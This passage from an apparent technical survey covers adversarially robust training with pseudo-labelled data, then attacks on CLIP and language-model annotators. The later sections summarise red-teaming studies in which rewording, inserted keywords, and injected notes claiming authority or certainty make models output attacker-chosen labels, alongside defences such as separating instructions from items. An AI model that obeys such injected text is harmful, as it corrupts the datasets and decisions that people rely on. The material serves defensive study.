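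The surest protection against both attacks is to train the annotator on the hand-labelled set alone, keep its normalisation statistics fixed, and label the pool once. The chain images might still get wrong labels, but those errors couldn't spread to the target. The team would give up any accuracy that training on the pool could have added, which is a large loss when there are few hand labels.

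## Training a model on the labels the annotator produced

After the annotator labels the pool, the team can train a student on it. If the student will also face attacks, it needs adversarial training too, which changes the effect of a wrong pseudo-label.

Suppose the annotator labels a perturbed photograph of a cat "dog". Ordinary training teaches the student that this one image is a dog, while adversarial training teaches it that every image in the surrounding ε-ball is a dog, including the original photograph. PGD pushes the image away from "dog", so it may undo the attacker's perturbation and leave an ordinary cat photograph labelled "dog". The student should then learn less of the faint dog pattern that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from such images. The error becomes more like ordinary label noise, which adversarially trained networks are slow to learn.

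### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues train a robust student in three steps:

1. Train an annotator on the hand-labelled items in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to give every pool item x̃ a pseudo-label ỹ.
3. Train the student on both sets by minimising

   Σ L_robust(x, y) + w × Σ L_robust(x̃, ỹ)

The first sum covers the hand-labelled items and the second covers the pool. The weight w lets the team rely less on the pseudo-labels. The robust loss comes from an earlier method called TRADES:

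L_robust(x, y) = −log p(y | x) + β × max over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term doesn't use the label. It penalises the student for changing its prediction anywhere in the ball, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

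Training the student can approximate the maximum with PGD or replace the worst perturbation with random Gaussian noise. Training with noise prepares the student for randomized smoothing, which gives labels with certificates.

### Why unlabelled items help

Carmon and colleagues justify the method with a model simple enough to calculate. Each item is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

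x = y × μ + noise

Here μ is a fixed list whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each entry is independent of the noise in the others. The ideal weights for a linear classifier are proportional to μ. The team can estimate μ by averaging y × x over its labelled items, since multiplying by y turns each item into μ plus noise.

When d is large, weights that point only roughly towards μ are good enough to score unaltered items, because most of the noise cancels. But an attack lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise in the weights increases this sum without raising the score. To withstand attacks, the team needs a much more precise average and therefore much more data.

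Carmon and colleagues scale the problem so that n₀ labelled items give an error rate of at most one third on unaltered items. Either of the following is then enough to bring the error rate under attack down to 0.1%:

- 4 × n₀ × ε² × √(d/n₀) labelled items
- n₀ labelled items and 288 × n₀ × ε² × √(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

With n₀ = 10, d = 10 million and ε = 0.25, that means either 2,500 labelled items, or ten labelled items and 180,000 unlabelled ones. This assumes the values satisfy a condition in the theorems that involves an unspecified constant. The second option takes 72 times as many items but no labels beyond the ten. An earlier theorem, which the paper cites, shows that no method using only labelled items can succeed with far fewer of them.

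The second route works even though up to a third of the pseudo-labels may be wrong. If a share A of them is right and the mistakes fall at random, the average of ỹ × x̃ is

(2A − 1) × μ + noise

At A = 2/3, the wrong labels cancel half of the right ones and leave a third of the signal. The average still points towards μ, and a larger pool reduces the noise. The number of items needed is proportional to 1/(2A − 1)², so at A = 2/3 the team needs nine times as many pseudo-labelled items as correctly labelled ones, and at A = 95% it needs about 1.2 times as many.

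The theorem assumes an unperturbed pool, but the same average can be worked out for a perturbed one. To fool an annotator with weights θ₁, the attacker changes x to x − εy × sign(θ₁). The annotator then assigns the label −y, and the item contributes

−y × x + ε × sign(θ₁)

to the student's average. The first part cancels one correctly labelled item, as any wrong label would. The second part is the same for every perturbed item, so a larger pool doesn't average it away.

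How much this matters depends on the annotator's accuracy on clean items. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the attacker perturbs a fifth of the pool, so the constant part has a size of 0.05 in each entry. If the annotator labels 95% of clean items correctly, A is 76% and the signal has a typical size of 0.52, so the student should do well. If it labels only two thirds of them correctly, A is 53% and the signal shrinks to 0.07, which is close to the attacker's contribution of 0.05.

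### Stability without labels

The argument that robustness needs items more than labels doesn't depend on this simple model. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, prove that for any classifier f,

error under attack ≤ share of items whose label an attack can change + ordinary error

The share of items whose label can change measures stability, and the team can estimate it without knowing a single correct label. Only the ordinary error requires hand labels. (The full theorem also allows for the limited size of the labelled sample.)

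For the same two-class model, Zhai and colleagues build a classifier without pseudo-labels. They find the direction in which the unlabelled items vary most, which is approximately that of μ or −μ, and use one labelled item to choose between the two. With enough unlabelled items, the classifier's error rate is at most 1% under attacks of up to ε = 0.5.

Training for stability on a perturbed pool is safer than trusting its pseudo-labels, but it doesn't always correct the student's mistakes. If the student already labels a perturbed cat "dog", it can satisfy the stability term by predicting "dog" throughout the ball, including at the original photograph. Montasser and colleagues' method avoids this only when the hand-labelled items narrow the choice of predictors enough that few such mistakes remain possible.

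### What the extra images added

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The added images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of that collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten.

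The student reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The noise-based student had certified accuracy of 63.8% against changes of up to 2/255, compared with 58.6% for the same training on labelled images alone.

The student gained about half as much from 100,000 extra images as from 500,000, so the gain grew more slowly than the number of images. When Carmon and colleagues removed all but 8,000 of the 50,000 hand labels in CIFAR-10, the student still beat one trained on all of them without extra images.

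Irrelevant images reduce the benefit. In the two-class model, if only half the unlabelled items are relevant, the team needs twice as many relevant ones, which means four times as many items in total. In practice, students still improved noticeably when half of the extra images were random pictures from the web collection.

They selected the highest-scoring images, which would be risky with a perturbed source because an attacker can raise a classifier's score for a class as easily as lower it. The selection could therefore favour perturbed images, just as a confidence filter can.

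### How much true labels would have added

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) tests three versions of unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). The first trains only for stability on the unlabelled images, using the student's current predictions as targets. The second fixes the targets in advance with an ordinary annotator, which makes it nearly identical to robust self-training. The third, UAT++, combines the two losses and worked best.

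They hid most of the labels in a standard dataset, trained a student on the rest, and compared it with an "oracle" student that had all the true labels. Carmon and colleagues made a similar comparison on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. All the pools in the table were unperturbed, and the attacks targeted only the test images.

| Method and dataset | Hand labels | Pool | Attack budget | Accuracy under attack without pool | With pseudo-labelled pool | With true labels for pool |
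|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 8/255 | 55.4% | 62.5% | not tested |
| Robust self-training, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| UAT++, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| UAT++, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Uesato and colleagues say that UAT++ captured over 95% of the improvement that true labels would have given, and elsewhere give 97.6% for CIFAR-10. The shares calculated from their reported accuracies are slightly lower. On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labels added 21.6 points and true labels would have added 23.0, which makes the share 94%. On SVHN it is 91%. The 97.6% figure seems to be the ratio of the two final accuracies, 54.1% and 55.5%, rather than the ratio of the two gains. Even by the lower figures, pseudo-labels gave nearly all the benefit of true labels.

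The size of the benefit is less certain when a student already has many labels. Uesato and colleagues also added 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. With the same network size as TRADES, UAT++ beat it by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but only 0.8 points under a much stronger one. With a far deeper network, UAT++ reached 56.3% accuracy under the stronger attack, 3.7 points above TRADES. They didn't report TRADES at that depth, so the larger network may account for part of the improvement.

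When Uesato and colleagues increased the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, lower than TRADES achieved without any extra images. They attribute the drop to the larger share of irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images taken from the same collection, so the two results may differ because the groups filtered it differently.

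### Is label quality the bottleneck?

*Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* argues that poor pseudo-labels are the bottleneck for students of this kind. The researchers kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, treated up to 46,000 other training images as the pool, and adversarially trained a small network on many combinations of pool size and pseudo-label accuracy. Better labels raised accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. Adding images helped when their labels were accurate but could hurt when they weren't.

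An annotator trained on only the 4,000 labelled images labelled about 73% of the pool correctly. Accuracy on SVHN, with 1,000 hand labels, was about 82%. Neither accuracy improved as the pool grew, because the annotator was not trained on the pool.

Uesato and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they varied label quality. They used 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels, with two patterns of error:

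- When they gave random images random wrong labels, the student's accuracy under attack hardly changed between 1% and 20% errors, and fell by less than ten points at 50%.
- When the errors came from a weaker annotator, accuracy under attack hardly changed between 7% and 23% errors. At 48%, the student was still 6.3 points better than one trained without the pool.

Students trained in the ordinary way were much more sensitive to an annotator's errors, losing about 0.8 points of accuracy on unaltered images for each extra percentage point of wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues suggest that robust students need the pool mainly for stability, which doesn't depend on correct labels.

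These findings can be reconciled. An annotator with a 27% error rate lies just outside the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little change, and the bottleneck experiment used smaller networks. In the table, true labels added only 0.4 points on SVHN, but the annotator there was trained on 73,000 labels and probably made few mistakes. Label quality therefore seems to matter most when hand labels are scarce.

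If a fifth of the running example's pool is perturbed, a standard annotator gets 24% of its labels wrong, which is close to the end of the flat range. But neither pattern of errors in these tests resembles the errors caused by an attack concentrated on one class. Such an attack can leave the student without a majority of correct labels to learn from.

### Labelling the pool again during training

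To improve the labels, *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* lets the annotator learn from the pool and update its labels as it trains. The simplest form of this is self-training, in which a network adds its own confident predictions to its training set. The network has difficulty correcting its confident mistakes because they stay in the training set, where further training reinforces them.

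Co-training uses two networks that start from different random weights and train on the labelled images in different orders. Each network learns the hand labels and also learns to agree with the other on the pool. If one mislabels a photograph, the other may correct it. In the experiment this worked at first, but after about 350 epochs the two networks had become nearly identical and could no longer correct each other.

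The final version, deep co-training, uses adversarial examples to keep the two networks from becoming too similar. Each network generates perturbed images that it misclassifies, and the other is trained to give each one the label that fits the original image. This teaches each network to avoid the other's weaknesses. Deep co-training raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on the size of the pool, and to between 89% and 92% on SVHN. A student trained adversarially on these labels was more accurate than one trained on the original annotator's labels, both on unaltered images and under PGD attacks with 5 and 20 steps. The CIFAR-10 attacks used a budget of 0.031. The paper reports the students' accuracies only in plots.

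The annotator in this method might also resist a perturbed pool better than a standard annotator would, because it trains on adversarial examples. But the adversarial training was meant to keep two networks different, and it used a single attack step with a budget of only 0.02. The pool came from the normal training images and wasn't perturbed before labelling. If an attacker's perturbations transfer between the two networks, both may give the same wrong label, and their agreement will then reinforce the error.

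Newer semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch label CIFAR-10 more accurately than deep co-training and need far fewer hand labels. However, any annotator that learns from the unlabelled pool, including both of these, is vulnerable to poisoning of that pool.

### Weighting items and softening labels

Training can also weight pool items differently. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) proposes SRST-AWR, which uses a teacher network to help calculate each item's weight in the robust part of the loss. In four comparisons with the same method with every weight set to 1, the adaptive weights raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.2 points on unaltered images and by 2.1 to 9.1 points under attack.

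The method also uses knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities instead of a single label. If the teacher assigns a photograph 60% to cat and 35% to dog, the student's training reflects that uncertainty. Distillation helped less than the weights did. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by about 1.7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 0.2.

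These soft labels help most when the teacher spreads its probability over several classes. An ordinary teacher can be so confident about a perturbed photograph that its soft label is almost a hard one, so a robust teacher should do better.

### Soft labels chosen under attack

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the attack when choosing soft labels. The attacker can shift the whole data distribution, up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions. This distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, usually based on how far each item moves. Within the limit, the attacker can change a few items a lot or many items a little.

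The method works on each unlabelled item x as follows:

1. For every possible label y, look for the altered item z that maximises

   loss(z, y) − γ × cost(z, x)

   and call the result J(y). The value γ is the price of moving an item, so a high γ means a weak attack.
2. Give each label a share of the item in proportion to exp( λ × J(y) ).
3. Update the student on the altered items, weighting each by its label's share.

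The parameter λ controls how much the student relies on its own predictions. Negative values are optimistic and favour labels with a low loss, while positive values are pessimistic and favour labels to which the student assigns a low probability. The table uses an invented item with losses J of 0.5 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 4.0 for "truck".

| λ | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
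| −1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| +1 | 3% | 5% | 93% |

With λ at minus infinity, the item gets a single hard label, and if γ is also infinite, the method becomes ordinary pseudo-labelling. Pessimism protects a student whose predictions on the pool are unreliable. Najafi and colleagues prove a limit on the student's average loss under attack that holds only if a large enough share of items have hand labels. The required share falls as λ rises and reaches zero at infinite pessimism. However, raising λ also raises the training loss, which makes the limit less useful.

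This method comes closer to the problem of a perturbed pool than robust self-training does, but the theorem still assumes a clean pool, with every item drawn from the true distribution. The attacker appears only afterwards, in the training loss and the final guarantee. A team could try to cover an attack on the pool by allowing a larger shift, so that the range of distributions the student is trained to handle includes the unperturbed one, but that wouldn't necessarily fix the labels.

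The linear annotator shows why. It gives the perturbed cat a score of −5.6, and an attack with the usual budget can move the score by 9.6 in either direction. The worst score is therefore +4 for the label "dog", with a loss of about 4, and −15.2 for "cat", with a loss of about 15. At λ = −1, "dog" still gets more than 99.99% of the item. Taking the attack into account makes the wrong label look even safer, because the attacker pushed the photograph well past the boundary.

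Najafi and colleagues removed labels from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images in two ways, but didn't perturb the unlabelled pool. Their method always beat ordinary pseudo-labelling and a version that used no unlabelled data. On SVHN it also beat virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that penalises unstable predictions on unlabelled images. On each of the other two datasets it did about as well as virtual adversarial training under one attack and worse under the other. They present these results as error curves.

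The method must attack each unlabelled item once for every possible label. The team has ten classes and hand labels for 1,000 of its 11,000 photographs, so training would take up to about nine times as long as with a full set of labels. A faster version considers only the most likely labels and often did better.

### A pool from a slightly different source

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the two-class model to unlabelled data from a shifted distribution. A classifier is trained on data from the original distribution and then labels the shifted data, and the student learns from those pseudo-labels. *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) drops the earlier paper's requirement that the two classes be well separated.

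Their student minimises

average robust loss on labelled items + λ × average robust loss on pool items

where each pool item carries the label that the student currently gives it. (Here λ is simply the weight on the pool.) A pool item close to the decision boundary has a high robust loss whichever side it is on, because a small shift changes its label. Training therefore moves the boundary away from crowded areas and into gaps between groups of items. This helps if the classes form separate clusters, which in the theorem they do.

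With m labelled items, n pool items and d numbers per item, the guarantee improves on the usual one for labelled data alone if

α ≤ O(d/m) and n ≥ Ω(m²/d)

Here α is the Wasserstein distance between the two sources, and O and Ω mean that the conditions hold up to unspecified constants. Doubling the number of hand labels halves the shift allowed in the pool and quadruples the number of pool items needed, because a student that already has many labels gains less from an imperfect pool.

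Training can require an enormous amount of unlabelled data. A standard guarantee requires about d/e² labels to get within a margin e of the best possible error rate. Saberi and colleagues can reach the same margin with d/e labels and d/e⁶ unlabelled items. If e is 0.1 and the constants are ignored, their method uses 90d fewer labels but requires a million times d unlabelled items.

A perturbed pool counts as a small shift by this measure. If the attacker moves a fifth of the photographs by the maximum ℓ₂ distance of 1.74 (eight levels in every colour value), the Wasserstein distance from the clean pool is at most 0.2 × 1.74, or about 0.35. For the team, d/m is about 3.1 and m²/d is about 326, so both conditions would hold if the constants were 1. The theorems use Wasserstein distance, but the paper's abstract describes the shift in terms of total variation, which would measure the share of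 the pool that changed, however small the changes.

But the theorem limits the kind of shift as well as its size. The pool must still consist of two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, whose centres and spread have changed only slightly. An attacker who perturbs a fifth of the pool leaves four groups: clean cats, perturbed cats, clean dogs and perturbed dogs. The perturbed groups lie on the wrong side of the annotator's boundary, or in the gap where the student would otherwise put its own boundary. The theorem doesn't cover this case, even though the average shift is small.

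Saberi and colleagues tested the method with natural and simulated shifts, not with an attacker. On simulated data with 200 numbers per item, a classifier trained on ten labelled items was 59% accurate. Adding 10,000 unlabelled items raised accuracy to 82% when they came from the same source as the labelled ones, and to 81% when the source had shifted by half the distance from the origin to a class centre. With 10,000 labelled items and no unlabelled ones, accuracy was 83%.

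They also trained classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue in microscope images. The labelled images showed colon tissue, and the pool came from a separate collection of lymph node images. With 50 labels, adding 3,000 pool images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. With 300 labels, adding 8,000 pool images raised it from 87% to 90%, compared with 94% for a classifier trained on 32,000 labelled images. All these figures are for unaltered test images.

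## Language and vision-language models as annotators

The annotators described so far learned their task from hand-labelled examples. Many teams now use zero-shot annotation, in which a general model not trained for the task labels each item from a written description of the classes. This saves work, but it means unrelated projects often label their data with the same few public models. A text item can also contain words that the model treats as part of its instructions.

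### How a general model labels an item

For images, the usual choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. CLIP's training brought the embeddings of pictures and their captions close together. Labelling follows a recipe that *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises:

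1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a cat", and compute its embedding.
2. Compute the photograph's embedding.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the photograph and each sentence, which is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Choose the class with the highest similarity.

CLIP converts similarities to probabilities by multiplying them by about 100, taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.20 to "truck", "cat" gets a probability of 95%. An attacker only has to close the 0.03 gap in similarity between "cat" and "dog" to change the label.

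For text, the team writes a prompt that contains an instruction, the allowed labels and the item to label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends explicit verbs such as "classify", a short description of the model's role and a few labelled examples. The model outputs a label, or the team's software reads the probability of each allowed label. The model receives the instruction and the item as one stretch of text, so it has to distinguish one from the other.

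A team can then train a student model on these labels. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (Chung and Chen, 2025) labels eight datasets using CLIP for images, FLAN-T5 and RoBERTa for text, and Whisper for audio. The student has two outputs that share one network. The main output learns from hand labels and ordinary semi-supervised training, and the second learns to predict the zero-shot labels. Wrong zero-shot labels therefore affect the main output only through the shared network. The method reduced errors by up to 56% compared with traditional semi-supervised methods. Chung and Chen tested labels from small, inaccurate models but not labels for perturbed items.

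They compare their method with doubly robust self-training, which adds up three losses:

loss on true labels of hand-labelled items − loss on zero-shot labels of the same items + loss on zero-shot labels of all items

If the zero-shot labels are poor on the hand-labelled items, the second term offsets the errors they introduce in the third. But if an attacker perturbs only the pool, the hand-labelled items stay clean and the annotator labels them well. The first two terms then nearly cancel, and the student learns the pool's wrong labels at full weight.

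### One perturbation, many annotators

PGD against an ordinary annotator uses its class scores, but an attack on an encoder needs no classes because it only has to move an image's embedding away from its original position. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) first subtract the average embedding of a sample of images, because some encoders' embeddings all lie to one side of zero. They then take 50 gradient steps that lower the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and the original's. In their tests, a typical colour value changed by about 2.6 levels out of 255.

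The table gives their results for a small version of DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. They attached a classifier and a segmenter to it. The segmenter marks each object's pixels.

| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Classifier | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Segmenter | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Encoder alone | 0.1% | 11.6 |

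The attack on the encoder did almost as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. On CLIP, the same method lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set with 1,000 classes, from 55.95% to 0.03%. It also worked on PaliGemma, a vision-language model, without using its language model. A score that compares PaliGemma's captions with human ones fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked both the embedding and attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the image. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, they changed the labels of 97% to 98% of ImageNetV2 images on three encoders. PGD with access to the correct labels succeeded on nearly 100%, so an attacker who doesn't know the task is almost as effective.

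These attacks don't push an image towards a particular wrong label, so they are better suited to spoiling a dataset than to getting cats labelled "dog". Pulfer and colleagues found that the perturbations seldom transferred from one encoder to another, and saw no clear pattern in when they did. Fine-tuning could protect an encoder, but only if it changed all the weights. On perturbed images, three fully fine-tuned encoders were 84% to 92% accurate. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, accuracy was 10% to 16%. Zero-shot annotation normally uses the encoder as published, so it lacks this protection.

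### Robust versions of CLIP

A team can replace CLIP's image encoder with an adversarially trained one and leave the text encoder alone. The two standard methods both use PGD to find the perturbations. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training on labelled ImageNet photographs, with the class sentences as the possible labels. FARE needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of every perturbed image close to the one that the original CLIP encoder, f₀, gives the clean image:

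minimise over f: average over x of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ]

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) tested these encoders with 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On average across 15 datasets not used for fine-tuning, the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 62.5% to 7.9% and TeCoA's from 53.6% to 31.3%. FARE's accuracy under attack was 30.9%.

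On CIFAR-10, CLIP labelled 88.2% of clean images and 7.6% of perturbed ones correctly, compared with 72.0% and 33.0% for TeCoA. With a fifth of the running example's pool perturbed, CLIP would therefore label 72% of the images correctly and TeCoA 64%. TeCoA becomes the better annotator once the attacker has perturbed about 39% of the pool.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports much better results for the same two defences at the same budget. Under attack, TeCoA's accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 58.9% on one group of datasets, and rose from 17.2% to 17.8% on pictures of scenes. Perturbations computed on the defended encoder should not raise its accuracy, so these may have been computed on the original CLIP. If so, the results would show resistance only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and the lower figures are the safer guide.

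Later methods try to lose less accuracy on clean images. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), PMG-AFT uses the original CLIP to constrain the fine-tuning, and TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to keep its attention on the parts of the image that match the class description. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on both clean and perturbed images, including at budgets above 1/255. CARE, the method in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, trains several robust encoders from the same starting point and keeps their embeddings aligned. All these results come from classifying standard test sets, so they estimate how many labels an encoder would get right. None of the tests included labelling a pool and training a student on those labels.

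### Text that misleads the annotator

Text has no natural equivalent of the ε-ball. An altered item counts as adversarial if its correct label is unchanged, and a person or another model has to judge whether it is.

An attacker can reword an item so that a language model mislabels it. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had one language model rewrite messages until another mislabelled them, with a further check to reject versions that changed the original meaning. The tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. Their stronger method changed 47% to 97% of GPT-4o's correct labels, depending on the dataset, at an average cost of seven cents per message. A separate classifier also mislabelled between 68% and 100% of the successful versions. Random typos and simple synonyms changed at most about 1% of labels.

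Some of these successful attacks may not have caused real labelling errors. Sultana and colleagues found that reworded hate speech was often less aggressive and that rewritten spam often lacked the original links and phone numbers, so a new label of "harmless" may sometimes have been right.

Keywords can also mislead an annotator. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) studied labels that rate how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. Search engineers use such labels to test and train ranking systems. When the researchers inserted the query into passages of random words, GPT-4 with a basic prompt gave about 26% of them the top score. GPT-4o was far more resistant. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that inserted queries and keywords had little effect on two other language-model judges, but that inserted sentences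 had a large one. The weakness therefore varies between models, and a model that passes one test may fail another.

Finally, the item can contain text that the model takes as an instruction or as an authoritative statement about the label. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured the effect of such text in industrial documents, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) in security logs, and *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in news articles. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted when the prompt had no special defence.

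| Source | Task and model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sultana and colleagues | spam, hate speech, toxicity and false news; GPT-4o | 0–6% |
| Sultana and colleagues | same tasks; Llama-3-70B | 38–100% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | customs and hazard classification; several models | 59–64% |
| *Poisoning the Watchtower* | malicious log entries; GPT-4o mini | 0–68%, depending on the attack |
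| Yao and colleagues | news topics; three recent models, simple note | 21–60% |
| Yao and colleagues | same, with a claim of certainty added | 99–100% |

The wording of the injected text matters as much as the model. GPT-4o mini ignored every blunt command to disregard its instructions but often accepted text presented as coming from someone in authority. *FlipJev* (2026) found the same contrast in Jev, a model built to return decisions instead of free text. Common injected instructions changed none of its correct decisions about emails, but an automated search found suffixes that did.

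### Labels that change without an attacker

A language model's labels also depend on which model the team picks and how it words the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how these choices affect research conclusions. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

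One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. It then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The risk approached 70% when the statistical result was close to the threshold for significance, because a modest number of labelling errors can then reverse the conclusion.

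Missed effects were more common than false ones. But a researcher who wanted a particular answer could choose among the models and a handful of reworded prompts to produce a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real one existed, and to make a real effect disappear in 98.1% of cases. Careful prompt writing gave little protection, since prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk.

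This instability affects unaltered items, so it lowers C, the annotator's accuracy on clean data, whereas an attack on individual items lowers P, its accuracy on perturbed data. A team can measure the instability by labelling the same clean items with several models and prompts. To measure the effect of an attack, it has to keep the model and prompt fixed and compare each item with its altered version, as Yao and colleagues did.

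Relabelling the pool won't reliably separate the two problems. Attacked items change labels more often than clean ones, but most keep their wrong label. When Yao and colleagues repeated their prompts in a second session, two models gave the same answer as before for 98% to 100% of clean articles. Of the attacked articles that got the attacker's label in at least one session, 76% to 91% got it in both.

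### Separating instructions from the item

The most direct defence against injected instructions is to tell the model which text it should label and not obey. The team puts its instruction in the part of the prompt reserved for the operator, places the item in a marked field, and states that nothing in that field is an instruction. Some developers also train their models to give the operator's text priority. Sultana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to this training and note that Llama-3-70B treats everything as one stream of text.

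In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, structured prompting reduced the success of false claims of authority from 68% to 15%. Adding more defences didn't lower the rate, which was 22% when the researchers also cleaned the input and 33% when they restricted the form of the answer. Restricting the answer to the allowed labels can't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker wants the model to choose one of those labels. The test used 120 malicious log entries and one small model, so the 15% is a rough figure. The test also measured classification, not the quality of a labelled dataset.

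Separation also doesn't protect against rewording, because a reworded message contains no injected instruction. Sultana and colleagues asked a language model to detect altered messages. The model caught every injected instruction without a false alarm but missed at least 92% of the reworded messages. Paraphrasing each message before labelling it undid at most 40% of the successful rewordings, and often almost none.

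### Confidence and agreement

A confidence filter works no better here than it did for images. Yao and colleagues labelled 100 clean articles and set the confidence threshold so that the filter would reject at most 5% of them. They then counted how many wrong labels caused by injected text would pass the filter.

In one example, a model gave a sports article a 100% probability of "Sports", but chose "World" with 80% after a simple note claiming another topic was added. Models were usually less confident about an attacked article than about its clean version, but a few clean articles are ambiguous, and keeping them required a threshold between 62% and 70%, which the attacked article passed. Across three models, the filter missed 51% to 70% of the wrong labels caused by the simple note and 99% to 100% of those caused by a note that claimed certainty. Raising the threshold to FixMatch's 95%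 wouldn't solve the problem, because text chosen by an automated search produced wrong labels with a median probability of 98% or 99%.

A team can instead ask several annotators and accept a label only when they agree. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Language models don't make independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. With n judges and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

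n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of model shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These papers tested judging or question answering without an attacker.

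Under attack, agreement between models, or between one model's repeated answers, can become worthless as evidence that a label is correct, because any model that can read an article can also read the attacker's note in it. Yao and colleagues gave a second model the articles whose labels the stronger note had changed, and it chose the same wrong label 99% to 100% of the time. When they asked the first model again with a differently worded question, it gave the attacker's label every time.

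Agreement between annotators may work better for images, because perturbations seldom transferred between the encoders that Pulfer and colleagues tested. Two annotators built on unrelated encoders should often disagree about a photograph perturbed against only one of those encoders. But an attacker who knows both encoders can run PGD against both at once, and none of these papers tests agreement against such an attack.

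### Checks by people

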